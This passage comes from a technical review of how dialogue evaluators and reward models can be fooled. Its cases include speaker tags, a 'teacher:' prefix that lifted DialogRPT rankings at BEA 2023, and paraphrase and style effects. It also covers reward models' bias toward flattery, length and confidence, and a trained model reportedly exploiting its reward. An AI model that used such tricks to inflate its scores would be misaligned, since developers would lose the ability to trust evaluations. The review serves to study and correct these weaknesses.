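Suppose the model gives the human response a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and gives the tagged version 60% and 40%. The direct rating is 5 for both, a tie that counts as a successful attack. The weighted ratings are 4.7 and 4.6, so the human response wins. Weighting had almost no effect for Khalid and Lee, but here it made a clear difference. The table shows Kendall's τ with human ratings of overall quality and the average attack success rate, both on DailyDialog:

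| Model | τ, direct | τ, weighted | Attack success, direct | Attack success, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.418 | 0.393 | 23% | 15% |
| Mixtral | 0.514 | 0.488 | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.488 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.526 | 10% | 3% |

For all four models, weighting slightly lowers agreement with people and makes the attacks less successful. The attacks succeed three times as often against the unweighted version of GPT-4o as against the weighted one, so choosing between them by correlation alone would select the more vulnerable version.

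Most of that difference comes from ties. With weighted ratings, the success rate of speaker tags against GPT-4o falls from 27% to 3%. In most of the tied cases, then, the probabilities already favoured the untagged response but rounding to a whole number hid this, so these failures reflect insensitivity rather than a preference for tags. GPT-3.5's failures on repeated context fall from 40% to 9% on Topical-Chat, so most of those were also ties. On DailyDialog they fall only from 48% to 39%, so GPT-3.5 often does rate the copied turn higher.

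Ties may also explain why direct ratings correlate better with human ratings. The usual version of τ for tied data doesn't count a tie as a mistake. If an evaluator orders six of ten pairs correctly, one wrongly and ties on three, and the human ratings contain no ties, this version of τ is 5 / √(7 × 10), or about 0.60. If the evaluator broke its three ties at random, τ would average 0.50. Weighting breaks ties with more information than random choice, but for close pairs that information may not match human opinion. The advantage of direct ratings is also less general than the paper claims. On Topical-Chat, weighting slightly raised τ for every model except GPT-4o.

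Two versions of GPT-4 are an even clearer example of how correlation can miss a weakness. With direct ratings on DailyDialog, a January 2024 preview and GPT-4o had nearly the same τ (0.560 and 0.562), but a tag identifying the speaker as a user succeeded against the preview in 86% of conversations and against GPT-4o in 39%. The researchers caution that their results apply only to the versions they tested, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

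### Earlier tests on damaged and false responses

The seven models Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023 show the same mismatch between correlation and robustness. On average, PaLM 2 detected 40% of the damaged responses, the most of any model, while GPT-3.5 detected 23%. But their average correlations with the reference ratings were almost equal, at 0.54 for PaLM 2 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was particularly weak on dull responses. Its interestingness score fell by more than the required 0.2 in only 11% of cases, compared with 43% for PaLM 2.

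Zhang and colleagues also damaged whole conversations. GPT-3.5 detected 73% of the conversations with replaced turns and 54% of those with shuffled turns, but only 10% of those with duplicated turns. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B detected 67% of the conversations with duplicated turns but only 16% of the shuffled ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave ratings from 1 to 5, while the open models' scores were probabilities of "Yes". A drop of 0.2 means something different in each case unless the scores are first put on a common scale, so comparisons between the two kinds of model are uncertain.

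Responses can also be fluent, relevant and false. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, built two test sets around questions with only one correct answer:

- KdConv-ADV uses Chinese conversations. It has 91 contexts with one correct answer and 91 open-ended ones. For each context with one correct answer, GPT-4 wrote candidate responses, and the researchers changed the key facts in them. They kept the three candidates that shared the fewest words with the reference response. The evaluators did not receive the facts.
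- DSTC7-ADV uses 342 questions about videos. The researchers reversed the meaning of correct responses, for instance by changing "is" to "is not". The evaluators did receive a description of each video.

In one conversation, a speaker asks which part of Japan the film director Hayao Miyazaki comes from. ChatGPT scored the correct answer, Tokyo, 0.8 for coherence and 0.9 for consistency, but gave "He is from Taipei, Taiwan" 1.0 for both. Even with the facts supplied, a response claiming that there were seven people in a video got 0.9 for consistency, although the video's description mentions only one.

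On the KdConv-ADV questions with one correct answer, ChatGPT's scores had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.02 with human ratings. BLEU reached 0.69, probably because Liu and colleagues also scored the reference response, which matches itself perfectly. BLEU's high correlation shows that people rated the true and false answers very differently, but not that BLEU is a good evaluator. ChatGPT's scores did not reflect that difference. On DSTC7-ADV, ChatGPT's correlation was close to zero among the adversarial responses but 0.37 over the whole set. This suggests that it can sometimes tell true responses from false ones, although it still scored many false ones far too high.

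These results are better evidence of insensitivity than of bias, because the test does not show that ChatGPT generally prefers false answers. They are also dated, because ChatGPT in 2023 had to rely on what it had memorised about Miyazaki's birthplace.

### Style against substance in reward models

For a reward model, the context is usually a user's message. Most reward models use the same loss as DialogRPT, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other.

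*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong explanation's score to 4.66. The 0.18 gap between this longer wrong answer and the correct one implies that a person would choose the wrong answer 54% of the time.

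RM-Bench tests this systematically with 1,327 prompts on general chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt:

- Normal: both responses have the same style (three comparisons).
- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style (three comparisons).
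- Hard: the incorrect response has the more elaborate style (three comparisons).

A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well on all three levels. Skywork-Reward, among the best reward models of the time, was right in only 46.6% of the hard comparisons. The version based on Llama 3.1 averaged 70.1% overall. If that average weights the three levels equally and both figures belong to the same model, its accuracy on the easy and normal levels together was about 82%. Skywork-Reward could therefore often recognise the correct response and was not just guessing, but in the hard comparisons the effect of style was about strong enough to cancel that ability.

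Style is not fully separate from content here, because a detailed answer usually contains more information than a concise one. This matters less than it would in a pure length test, since extra detail can't make up for a central factual error. Among the detailed chat responses, the incorrect ones average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a preference for longer responses slightly affects an evaluator's score even in a normal comparison.

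### The same answers in other words

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, edited response pairs from RewardBench, a widely used set in which the better response is known. The best reward models exceeded 95% accuracy on the original pairs. The edits changed both responses in ways that should not affect which is better, such as paraphrasing them, translating them into Spanish and back, adding typos, or putting spaces around the punctuation. Ten leading reward models all became less accurate, and the model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs often lost its lead after an edit.

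Lower accuracy after paraphrasing shows that a score depends on wording, but not which wording it favours. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of a specific format in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in some cases from above 95% to 73%. Part of the models' high accuracy on RewardBench had therefore come from recognising the box, a spurious feature.

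Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response r and its paraphrase r̃ similar scores. With s as the human score, the loss for each response is

[F(c, r) − s]² + α [F(c, r) − F(c, r̃)]²

The second term grows with the gap between the two scores, and α, set to 10, determines how much that gap matters. This table gives results in per cent before and after the repair. The edited pairs cover all 28 kinds of edit, some of which also change the user's message.

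| RewardBench category | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The paper highlights that the repair roughly halves the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest comes from a 3.6-point gain on the edited pairs. On Safety, the repaired model was less accurate on both kinds of pair. Oddly, training on paraphrases hardly reduced the loss from paraphrasing on Chat Hard and slightly increased it on Reasoning, although it helped with other edits on Reasoning.

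The repaired model was more useful for choosing responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or when the picked responses were used as training data, the repaired model's results won up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary model's, as judged by Llama-3-70B. Human judges might not have found the same advantage, because Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases for the training data.

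### Flattery, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, varied five features one at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing with or praising the user) and vagueness. For each feature they used 100 single-turn questions. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compares these two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original answer, so both responses carry traces of machine rewriting, not just the one with the added feature.

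Three people chose the better response in each pair, and the majority decided. The study reports two measures for an evaluator. One is the share of pairs in which it prefers the response with more of the feature, which one can compare with the same share for people. The other is the share of pairs in which it disagrees with the human majority. Four reward models from the Skywork and GRM families, all trained on the same collection of preferences, gave these results on average:

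- Length: they preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%.
- Jargon: they preferred the more technical response in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%.
- Vagueness: they preferred the vaguer response in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half.
- Lists: they preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs, but so did people, at about the same rate.
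- Flattery: they preferred the flattering response slightly less often than people did.

The jargon result shows why bias in such a test should be measured against human choices rather than 50%. The reward models chose the response with jargon in slightly under half the pairs, but that was more than twice as often as people did. They chose lists in nine pairs out of ten, which matches human preference and so is not a bias by this standard. The list result needs some caution because the paper prints the prompt for removing flattery in place of the one for removing list formatting, though this may be only a printing error.

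Bharadwaj and colleagues also prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the responses. These models preferred the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. The models also differed considerably from people on length and vagueness. So prompted models that recognise a stock phrase may still favour a response that praises the user's question as insightful.

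The human judgments are less reliable than the majority verdicts make them appear. The paper measures agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75% on this measure. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so individual verdicts on these features were close to random. Even a good evaluator would often disagree with such a majority. This may be why the reward models disagreed with it in 40.6% of the flattery pairs, although their overall preference for flattery was close to the human one. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges for that feature were the paper's authors, who knew what was being tested.

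The longer response in a length pair can contain more information. In the paper's example, the short answer lists the benefits of exercise, and the longer one also mentions jogging, cycling and exercising for 30 minutes a day. People still chose the shorter response in most pairs, so the reward models do not prefer longer responses only because they contain information that people value.

The training data may be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of two responses was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can exaggerate mild preferences like these. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes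 the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, which understates the problem because the two correlations have opposite signs.

All of these questions are in English and have no earlier turns. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that longer conversations could be especially informative about flattery, since a user can repeat an opinion and the system's answers can gradually shift toward it.

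### Training against a feature

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the feature goes with the worse response. They took pairs where neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the response that people had rejected, and trained the model to prefer the other one. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature changed the results by these amounts, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

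| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The repair clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. It also weakened the models' preference for longer responses, but the evidence doesn't establish that this brought them closer to human choices. For lists and flattery, disagreement with people may have increased. The models had not preferred these features more than people did, so training against them pushed the preference below the human level. This is a general risk of the method, because the worse response in each added pair always has the feature, so a model can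 learn the opposite bias. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found signs of such overcorrection in reward models that others had already trained to avoid length bias. They tested five models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. On school mathematics problems, each model compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). An unbiased model should choose the correct solution equally often in both cases. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the concise correct solution no more often than chance but favoured the padded one, which is the classic length bias. Several newer models instead chose the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was padded.

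All five models also penalized hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. Every model scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. A sensible ranking, from best to worst, is a direct correct answer, a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a system for sounding certain when it is wrong.

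### Removing a feature from a trained model

The repair that Fein and colleagues propose requires no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a vector h. The researchers average this vector over padded answers and over concise answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which padding moves the vector. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

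h′ = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, if p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), then p · h is 3 and h′ is (0, 2). The model computes its score from h′, so the first coordinate no longer affects it. Because the method removes the information instead of rewarding its opposite, it can reduce a bias in either direction. It narrowed the gap between concise and padded answers for both the DeBERTa model and the newer models that penalised length. When the direction removed was one for hedging, the models came to prefer direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly.

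*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects a trained model during scoring. It targets five stylistic features that a program can measure, such as the number of characters and paragraph breaks in a response.

A preference for flattery is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues found that neither this preference nor one for the writing style of particular language models corresponded well to a single direction. This is plausible, since whether "You're right" is flattery depends on whether the user is right, while length can be measured from the response alone.

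*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes a reward model's preferences visible by giving each behaviour on a written list its own numerical weight. The model learned these weights from choices that the language model Gemma made when instructed to follow the principles published for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), yet its weight came out positive. The paper proposes forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviours and negative weights for desirable ones. This works only if somebody can decide in advance whether a behaviour is desirable, which is easier for flattery than for length, because extra words can make a response better or worse.

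Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature can strengthen its bias toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that length and sycophancy biases are closely linked. In one study it cites, a system trained to exploit only one of them also came to exploit the other. The paper also warns against removing the length preference entirely, because part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information. Without any correction, the reward rises little beyond roughly 100 tokens, as one would expect if later words usually add less than earlier ones.

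## What a passed or failed test shows

When an evaluator fails many items in a test suite, it is tempting to conclude that nobody should use it to compare dialogue systems. That conclusion depends on four steps:

1. The adversarial response is worse than the original.
2. The evaluator does not score it lower.
3. The evaluator therefore prefers the feature that the manipulation changed.
4. Its verdicts on real systems are therefore unreliable.

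Each step needs its own evidence, and a high error rate supplies evidence only for the second.

### Whether the adversarial response is worse

An editing rule meant to make a response worse sometimes produces one that is as good as the original. Label validity is the share of items whose assumed quality people confirm. For Khalid and Lee's suite, it was 84% of 250 items, leaving 40 faulty ones. A perfect evaluator could therefore have an error rate of up to about 16%, because correct verdicts on faulty items may be scored as failures.

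Let v be the label validity, e the error rate on valid items and w the error rate on faulty ones. The reported error rate is then

E = v e + (1 − v) w

Since w can be anything from 0 to 1, e must lie between (E − 1 + v) / v and E / v, within the limits of 0 and 1. With v = 0.84, DialogRPT's results on DailyDialog allow these ranges:

| Manipulation | Reported error rate | Possible error rate on valid items |
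|---|---|---|
| Speaker sensitiveness | 98% | 98–100% |
| Contradiction | 78% | 74–93% |
| Entailment | 30% | 17–36% |
| Vocabulary diversity | 14% | 0–17% |

Faulty test items can't explain DialogRPT's failures on copied answers, but they could explain just over half of its failures on entailment and all of its failures on vocabulary diversity.

These ranges assume that every manipulation has the same label validity, which is unlikely. If the 250 items were spread evenly, Khalid and Lee checked about 21 for each of the twelve manipulations, so nearly all of the 40 faulty items could belong to two of them. Entailment is plausibly one of the two, because it sometimes substitutes a later turn from the same conversation, which can be a good response.

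Human ratings from a study of ADEM show how much a test's validity depends on the edit. When Sai and colleagues removed 25 very common words, such as "the" and "of", people still rated the responses 4.6 out of 5 on average. The average fell to 4.2 when a longer list of function words was removed, and to 2.78 when only nouns, pronouns and verbs were kept. ADEM scored the edited response above the original in 60%, 38% and 57% of cases, respectively. The 57% is much better evidence against ADEM than the 60%, because people found little wrong with the responses that lacked only the 25 common words.

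Using a language model as the judge creates a different problem. In AdvEval, PaLM 2 both writes the adversarial responses and supplies the trusted score G. Suppose that G is the true quality q plus an error g, and that the tested evaluator's score F is q plus an error f. Then

G − F = (q + g) − (q + f) = g − f

The true quality cancels out, so a search for a large gap finds responses that mislead the judge as well as responses that mislead the evaluator. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the judge's average share of the gap is

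σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_f²)

where σ_g and σ_f are the standard deviations of the errors. With values of 10 and 20 points, the judge's error accounts for a fifth of the gap, or 10 points out of 50. Averaging eight ratings, as AdvEval does, removes only the part of the judge's error that varies from one rating to the next.

The human checks fit this account. Chen and colleagues report that the trusted scores matched human labels more than 80% of the time, but this average includes responses from two older attacks. On AdvEval's own responses, the scores matched 75% of the time for dialogue, 78% for summarization and 72% for question generation. The annotators agreed with each other at most 77% of the time, so some of these responses may have no clear correct label.

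The most direct remedy is to have people compare each adversarial response with its original, without telling them which is which, and keep only the items where they confirm the expected order. This costs more than automatic editing, but researchers need to collect these judgments only once per suite and can then use it to test any number of evaluators.

### Whether the result could be chance

An error rate from a sample has a standard error of about

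√(E (1 − E) / n)

For an error rate of 50% on 100 items, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 10 points, in each direction. Halving this margin takes about 400 items, and reducing it to one point takes about 10,000. The interval is narrower for error rates near 0% or 100%, extending only about 3 points each way for a rate of 98% on 100 items.

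Pang's coherence score had error rates of 46%, 50% and 47% on entailment in Khalid and Lee's three open-domain datasets. With 100 items each, these rates can't be distinguished from one another or from chance (50%). On co-reference, the same evaluator's rates were 3%, 58% and 74%, and sampling error can't explain a range that wide. Khalid and Lee report 144 error rates in all, so about seven 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true value even if all are correctly calculated.

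Comparing two evaluators on the same items requires more than their total failures. Suppose one fails 50 of 100 items and the other fails 40. If the first also fails all 40 items that the second fails, they differ on only ten items, all in the second's favour. Two equally good evaluators would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 tests. But if they differ on 50 items, 30 in favour of the second and 20 in favour of the first, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Published tables usually give only the totals, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

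The formula also assumes that items are independent, which is doubtful if a suite makes several from each conversation. In the 2025 benchmark by Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, seven fixed phrases compete with the same human response, and if the evaluator gives that response an unusually low score, many of the phrases may win together. With m items per conversation and a correlation r between their outcomes, the effective number of items is the actual number divided by

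1 + (m − 1) r

If r is 0.5, the 700 items from 100 conversations carry about as much information as 175 independent ones.

### What the evaluator is reacting to

Even a valid test item with a clear result doesn't show what caused the result, because one edit usually changes several features. For example, a copied answer adds both length and overlap, which researchers can separate by varying one at a time.

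Suppose one speaker asks where the car is, the other answers "Behind the library on Mill Street," and the first responds "Great, let's walk back." The scores in this table are invented:

| | Little overlap | More overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "Great, let's walk back." 0.30 | "Great, behind the library." 0.45 |
| Long | "My sister is learning the violin. Great, let's walk back." 0.35 | "Behind the library on Mill Street. Great, let's walk back." 0.55 |

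The score rises by 0.25 from the first response to the last, but comparing only those two doesn't separate the effect of length from that of overlap. Including the other two responses does. Extra length raises the score by 0.05 when there is little overlap and by 0.10 when there is more, an average of 0.075. Extra overlap raises it by 0.15 for shorter responses and by 0.20 for longer ones, an average of 0.175, so most of the rise comes from overlap.

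The control is imperfect because the sentence about the violin also changes the subject. An evaluator that penalises irrelevance would score that response lower, which would make the effect of length look smaller than it is. A second control could add a relevant sentence that shares no words with the context, such as "That isn't far at all." A conclusion is much more secure if both controls support it.

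Vasselli, Vasselli and colleagues (2023), in *NAISTeacher*, checked for a length effect in DialogRPT. Their system writes the teacher's next message in an online English lesson. GPT-3.5 proposes several messages, and the system picks the one with the highest DialogRPT score. To test whether DialogRPT favoured long messages, they added a request for three to five sentences to two of their prompts:

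| Type of message | Average words | Average DialogRPT score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the student | 30 → 41 | 36.4 → 34.7 |
| Follow-ups to the teacher's own message | 26 → 42 | 36.3 → 34.8 |

Another table in the paper also gives 34.7 for the shorter replies, so their score may not have dropped at all. Either way, the longer messages scored no higher, and the researchers found no evidence of length bias. But GPT-3.5 wrote new messages instead of padding the old ones, so less appealing content could have hidden a preference for length.

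DialogRPT often preferred a complete answer to a hint. In one lesson, the student had to build a sentence about electricity in Australia. A message that supplied the finished sentence scored 68.2, while one that pointed out the grammar and invited another attempt scored 50.3. The hint was about three times as long, so length can't explain this preference. The preference isn't always a fault, since someone who asks for a fact usually wants the complete answer.

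### Whether failures matter for real systems

An evaluator might fail a test suite and still rank two fluent dialogue systems correctly, because many test suites use responses that real systems don't produce, such as reversed sentences or sentences with every noun repeated three times. Khalid and Lee acknowledge that many of their manipulations are simplistic and suggest making them more human-like.

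A bias can change a ranking only if the systems differ in the feature concerned. In a simple linear model, the difference between the average scores of systems A and B is

F_A − F_B = (Q_A − Q_B) + b (S_A − S_B)

Q is a system's average quality on the evaluator's scale, S is how much of the favored feature its responses contain, and b is the strength of the bias. If both systems copy the context equally often, a preference for copying doesn't change their order. If A is better but B copies more, the evaluator ranks B higher when b (S_B − S_A) exceeds Q_A − Q_B.

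The objection is much weaker when the evaluator's scores help determine the responses. Deriu and colleagues showed that training a dialogue model on an evaluator's score can lead it to give the same response in every conversation. Selecting responses by score can also favour bad ones, even if people wrote all the candidates. Sai and colleagues searched about 470,000 real Twitter responses for those that ADEM would score highest in a given conversation. They calculated which response vector would get a high score, collected the 400 responses with the nearest vectors, and kept the best-scoring one. ADEM gave these responses an average of 3.62, compared with 2.75 for the original ones, and an exhaustive search raised the average to 3.93. But people gave 250 of ADEM's highest-scoring responses an average of only 1.9 out of 5.

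In one example, somebody says they are getting over a cold, and the original response is a wish that it clears up soon. People scored this response 5, and ADEM scored it 2.9. When a tweet about where to get an autographed copy was used as the response instead, people scored it 1 and ADEM scored it 3.9. The tweet is real and only its place in the conversation is artificial, so a system that retrieves existing responses by score could easily choose it.

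### The "teacher:" prefix at BEA 2023

A competition at BEA, a workshop on language technology for education, became an accidental test of DialogRPT. *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) describes how eight teams generated the teacher's next message for 273 excerpts from English lessons. The organisers ranked the entries on DialogRPT and on BERTScore, which compares a response with the real teacher's message. They then asked people who worked in education to compare responses from the top three entries and the real teacher.

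A team from Cornell University submitted GPT-4's responses twice, once unchanged and once with "teacher:" in front of each. The table gives the average rank on the two automatic measures and, for the responses that people compared, the order in which they placed them:

| Entry | DialogRPT, upvotes | DialogRPT, combined | Average automatic rank | Human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAISTeacher | 0.48 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 1 |
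| ADAIO, based on GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 3.0 | 2 |
| GPT-4 with "teacher:" | 0.52 | 0.47 | 3.0 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 6.0 | – |
| Real teacher | 0.37 | 0.32 | – | 4 |

The prefix raised the combined DialogRPT score from 0.36 to 0.47 and moved the responses from sixth place to first on that measure. DialogRPT ranks the three systems in the same order as people did until the prefix is added, which moves the system that people placed third to first. Without the prefix, another team's entry would have been the third system chosen for human evaluation.

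In the linear model, b is 0.11 if S is the share of responses with the prefix. GPT-4 was 0.10 behind NAISTeacher, so adding the prefix to every response was just enough to overtake it. With the prefix on only half of the responses, GPT-4's score would have been about 0.415, enough to pass ADAIO but not NAISTeacher.

One part of DialogRPT did react in the right direction. Its probability that the response was real and not random fell from 0.93 to 0.86. But the combined score averages this probability with the human-vs-machine score, which stayed at 0.98, so the average fell by only about 4%. The predicted upvotes rose by 30%, which outweighed that drop.

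The result doesn't show why the prefix raised DialogRPT's scores. The cause could be the word "teacher", the colon or the resemblance to a script. Submitting the same responses with "student:", with an unrelated word and a colon, and with "teacher" but no colon would help distinguish these explanations. Another team found that answering "Hello" to everything got the highest upvote score, so a high score doesn't require a word about teaching.

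The prefix also occurs in real model output. GPT-3.5 sometimes began its messages with "Teacher:" when Vasselli and colleagues were building NAISTeacher, and they removed it before scoring. If they had left it in, choosing by DialogRPT score would probably have favoured messages with the prefix.

In *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*, Hicke, Masand and colleagues at Cornell (2023) trained Flan-T5, a small language model, on a reward that gave equal weight to BERTScore and DialogRPT's upvote score. The model's DialogRPT score was 0.71 on the validation data and 0.34 on the test data. This drop suggests that the model had fitted the particular data, because a trick like the prefix should also work on new conversations. Hicke and colleagues took the high validation score as a sign that the model had learned to exploit the reward. They suspect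 that the drop came from the way the lessons were split into excerpts, or from a difference between the training and test sets.

The competition also provides some evidence in DialogRPT's favour. NAISTeacher chose its messages by DialogRPT score and still came first with human raters on all three of their questions: which message sounded more like a teacher, understood the student better and helped the student more. So an evaluator with serious weaknesses can be part of a good system, at least when most candidates are decent and the developers filter out obvious faults. But people didn't rate a version of NAISTeacher that chose its messages at random, so DialogRPT's contribution is unknown.

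A single competition can't establish whether robust evaluators rank real systems more accurately. A random order of three systems has a 1 in 6 chance of matching the human one. A proper study would measure the failure rates of many evaluators, have them all rank the same systems, and check whether those with fewer failures come closer to the human ranking. Eigler and colleagues studied a similar question about agreement with human ratings outside dialogue, and their results varied greatly with the task and the language.

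Tack and colleagues concluded that future competitions needed evaluators better suited to teaching. According to *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025), the 2025 competition focused on assessing tutors' responses instead of generating them, in mathematics dialogues where a student has made a mistake or is confused. The responses are realistic because they came from language models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1. But ordinary outputs like these don't separate quality from features such as length, so an evaluator could do well on them while relying on a spurious feature.

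### Why a pass proves little

A valid failure proves that an evaluator can make a particular mistake, but a pass doesn't rule that mistake out. If an evaluator passes all 100 items in a test, its true failure rate on items of that kind could still be as high as 3%, since an evaluator with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time.

Even a small failure rate can be important when an evaluator selects responses. Suppose that 1% of a system's candidates are bad responses that the evaluator scores above every good one. If the system generates 64 independent candidates for each context, the chance that at least one is of this kind is

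1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

The system would then give a bad response in almost half of all conversations, although the evaluator handles 99% of the candidates correctly.

A suite also covers only the faults its designers thought of. None of Khalid and Lee's twelve manipulations adds a speaker label, so their suite could not have revealed DialogRPT's preference for "teacher:", which emerged in a competition a year later. A suite limited to copied answers and repeated words would have missed the tendency of Pang's coherence score to favor dull responses.

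A pass may also depend on the dataset, as UniEval's results on copied context suggest. Chen and colleagues' tests of the larger version of PoE provide a striking example. These are the success rates of two rule-based edits against it, in per cent:

| Edit | DailyDialog | DREAM | MuTual | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 49 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negated earlier turn | 72 | 77 | 84 | 87 |

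Scrambling word order fools PoE about half the time on DailyDialog, but tests on only the other three datasets would suggest that PoE reliably detects it. PoE's weakness against negated turns appears on all four datasets, so it is much more likely to be general.

Developers can train an evaluator to pass a public test. Khalid and Lee released the code for their manipulations and suggested adding adversarial examples to an evaluator's training data or using the suite as a reward. This could improve the evaluator, but the suite would then mainly measure whether it had learned those particular edits. For example, after Chen and colleagues retrained PoE on TextFooler's responses, reporting only the new results against TextFooler would have made PoE look robust.

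A developer can get a misleading result even without training on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an evaluator, each with a true error rate of 50%, and tests each on a separate sample of 100 items. The best version will have an error rate of about 41% on average, purely by luck. Retesting that version on new items would correct this, but it would not show whether the evaluator has merely learned to recognise the edits. To test for that, the designers have to keep whole types of manipulation out of the public suite and test on those.
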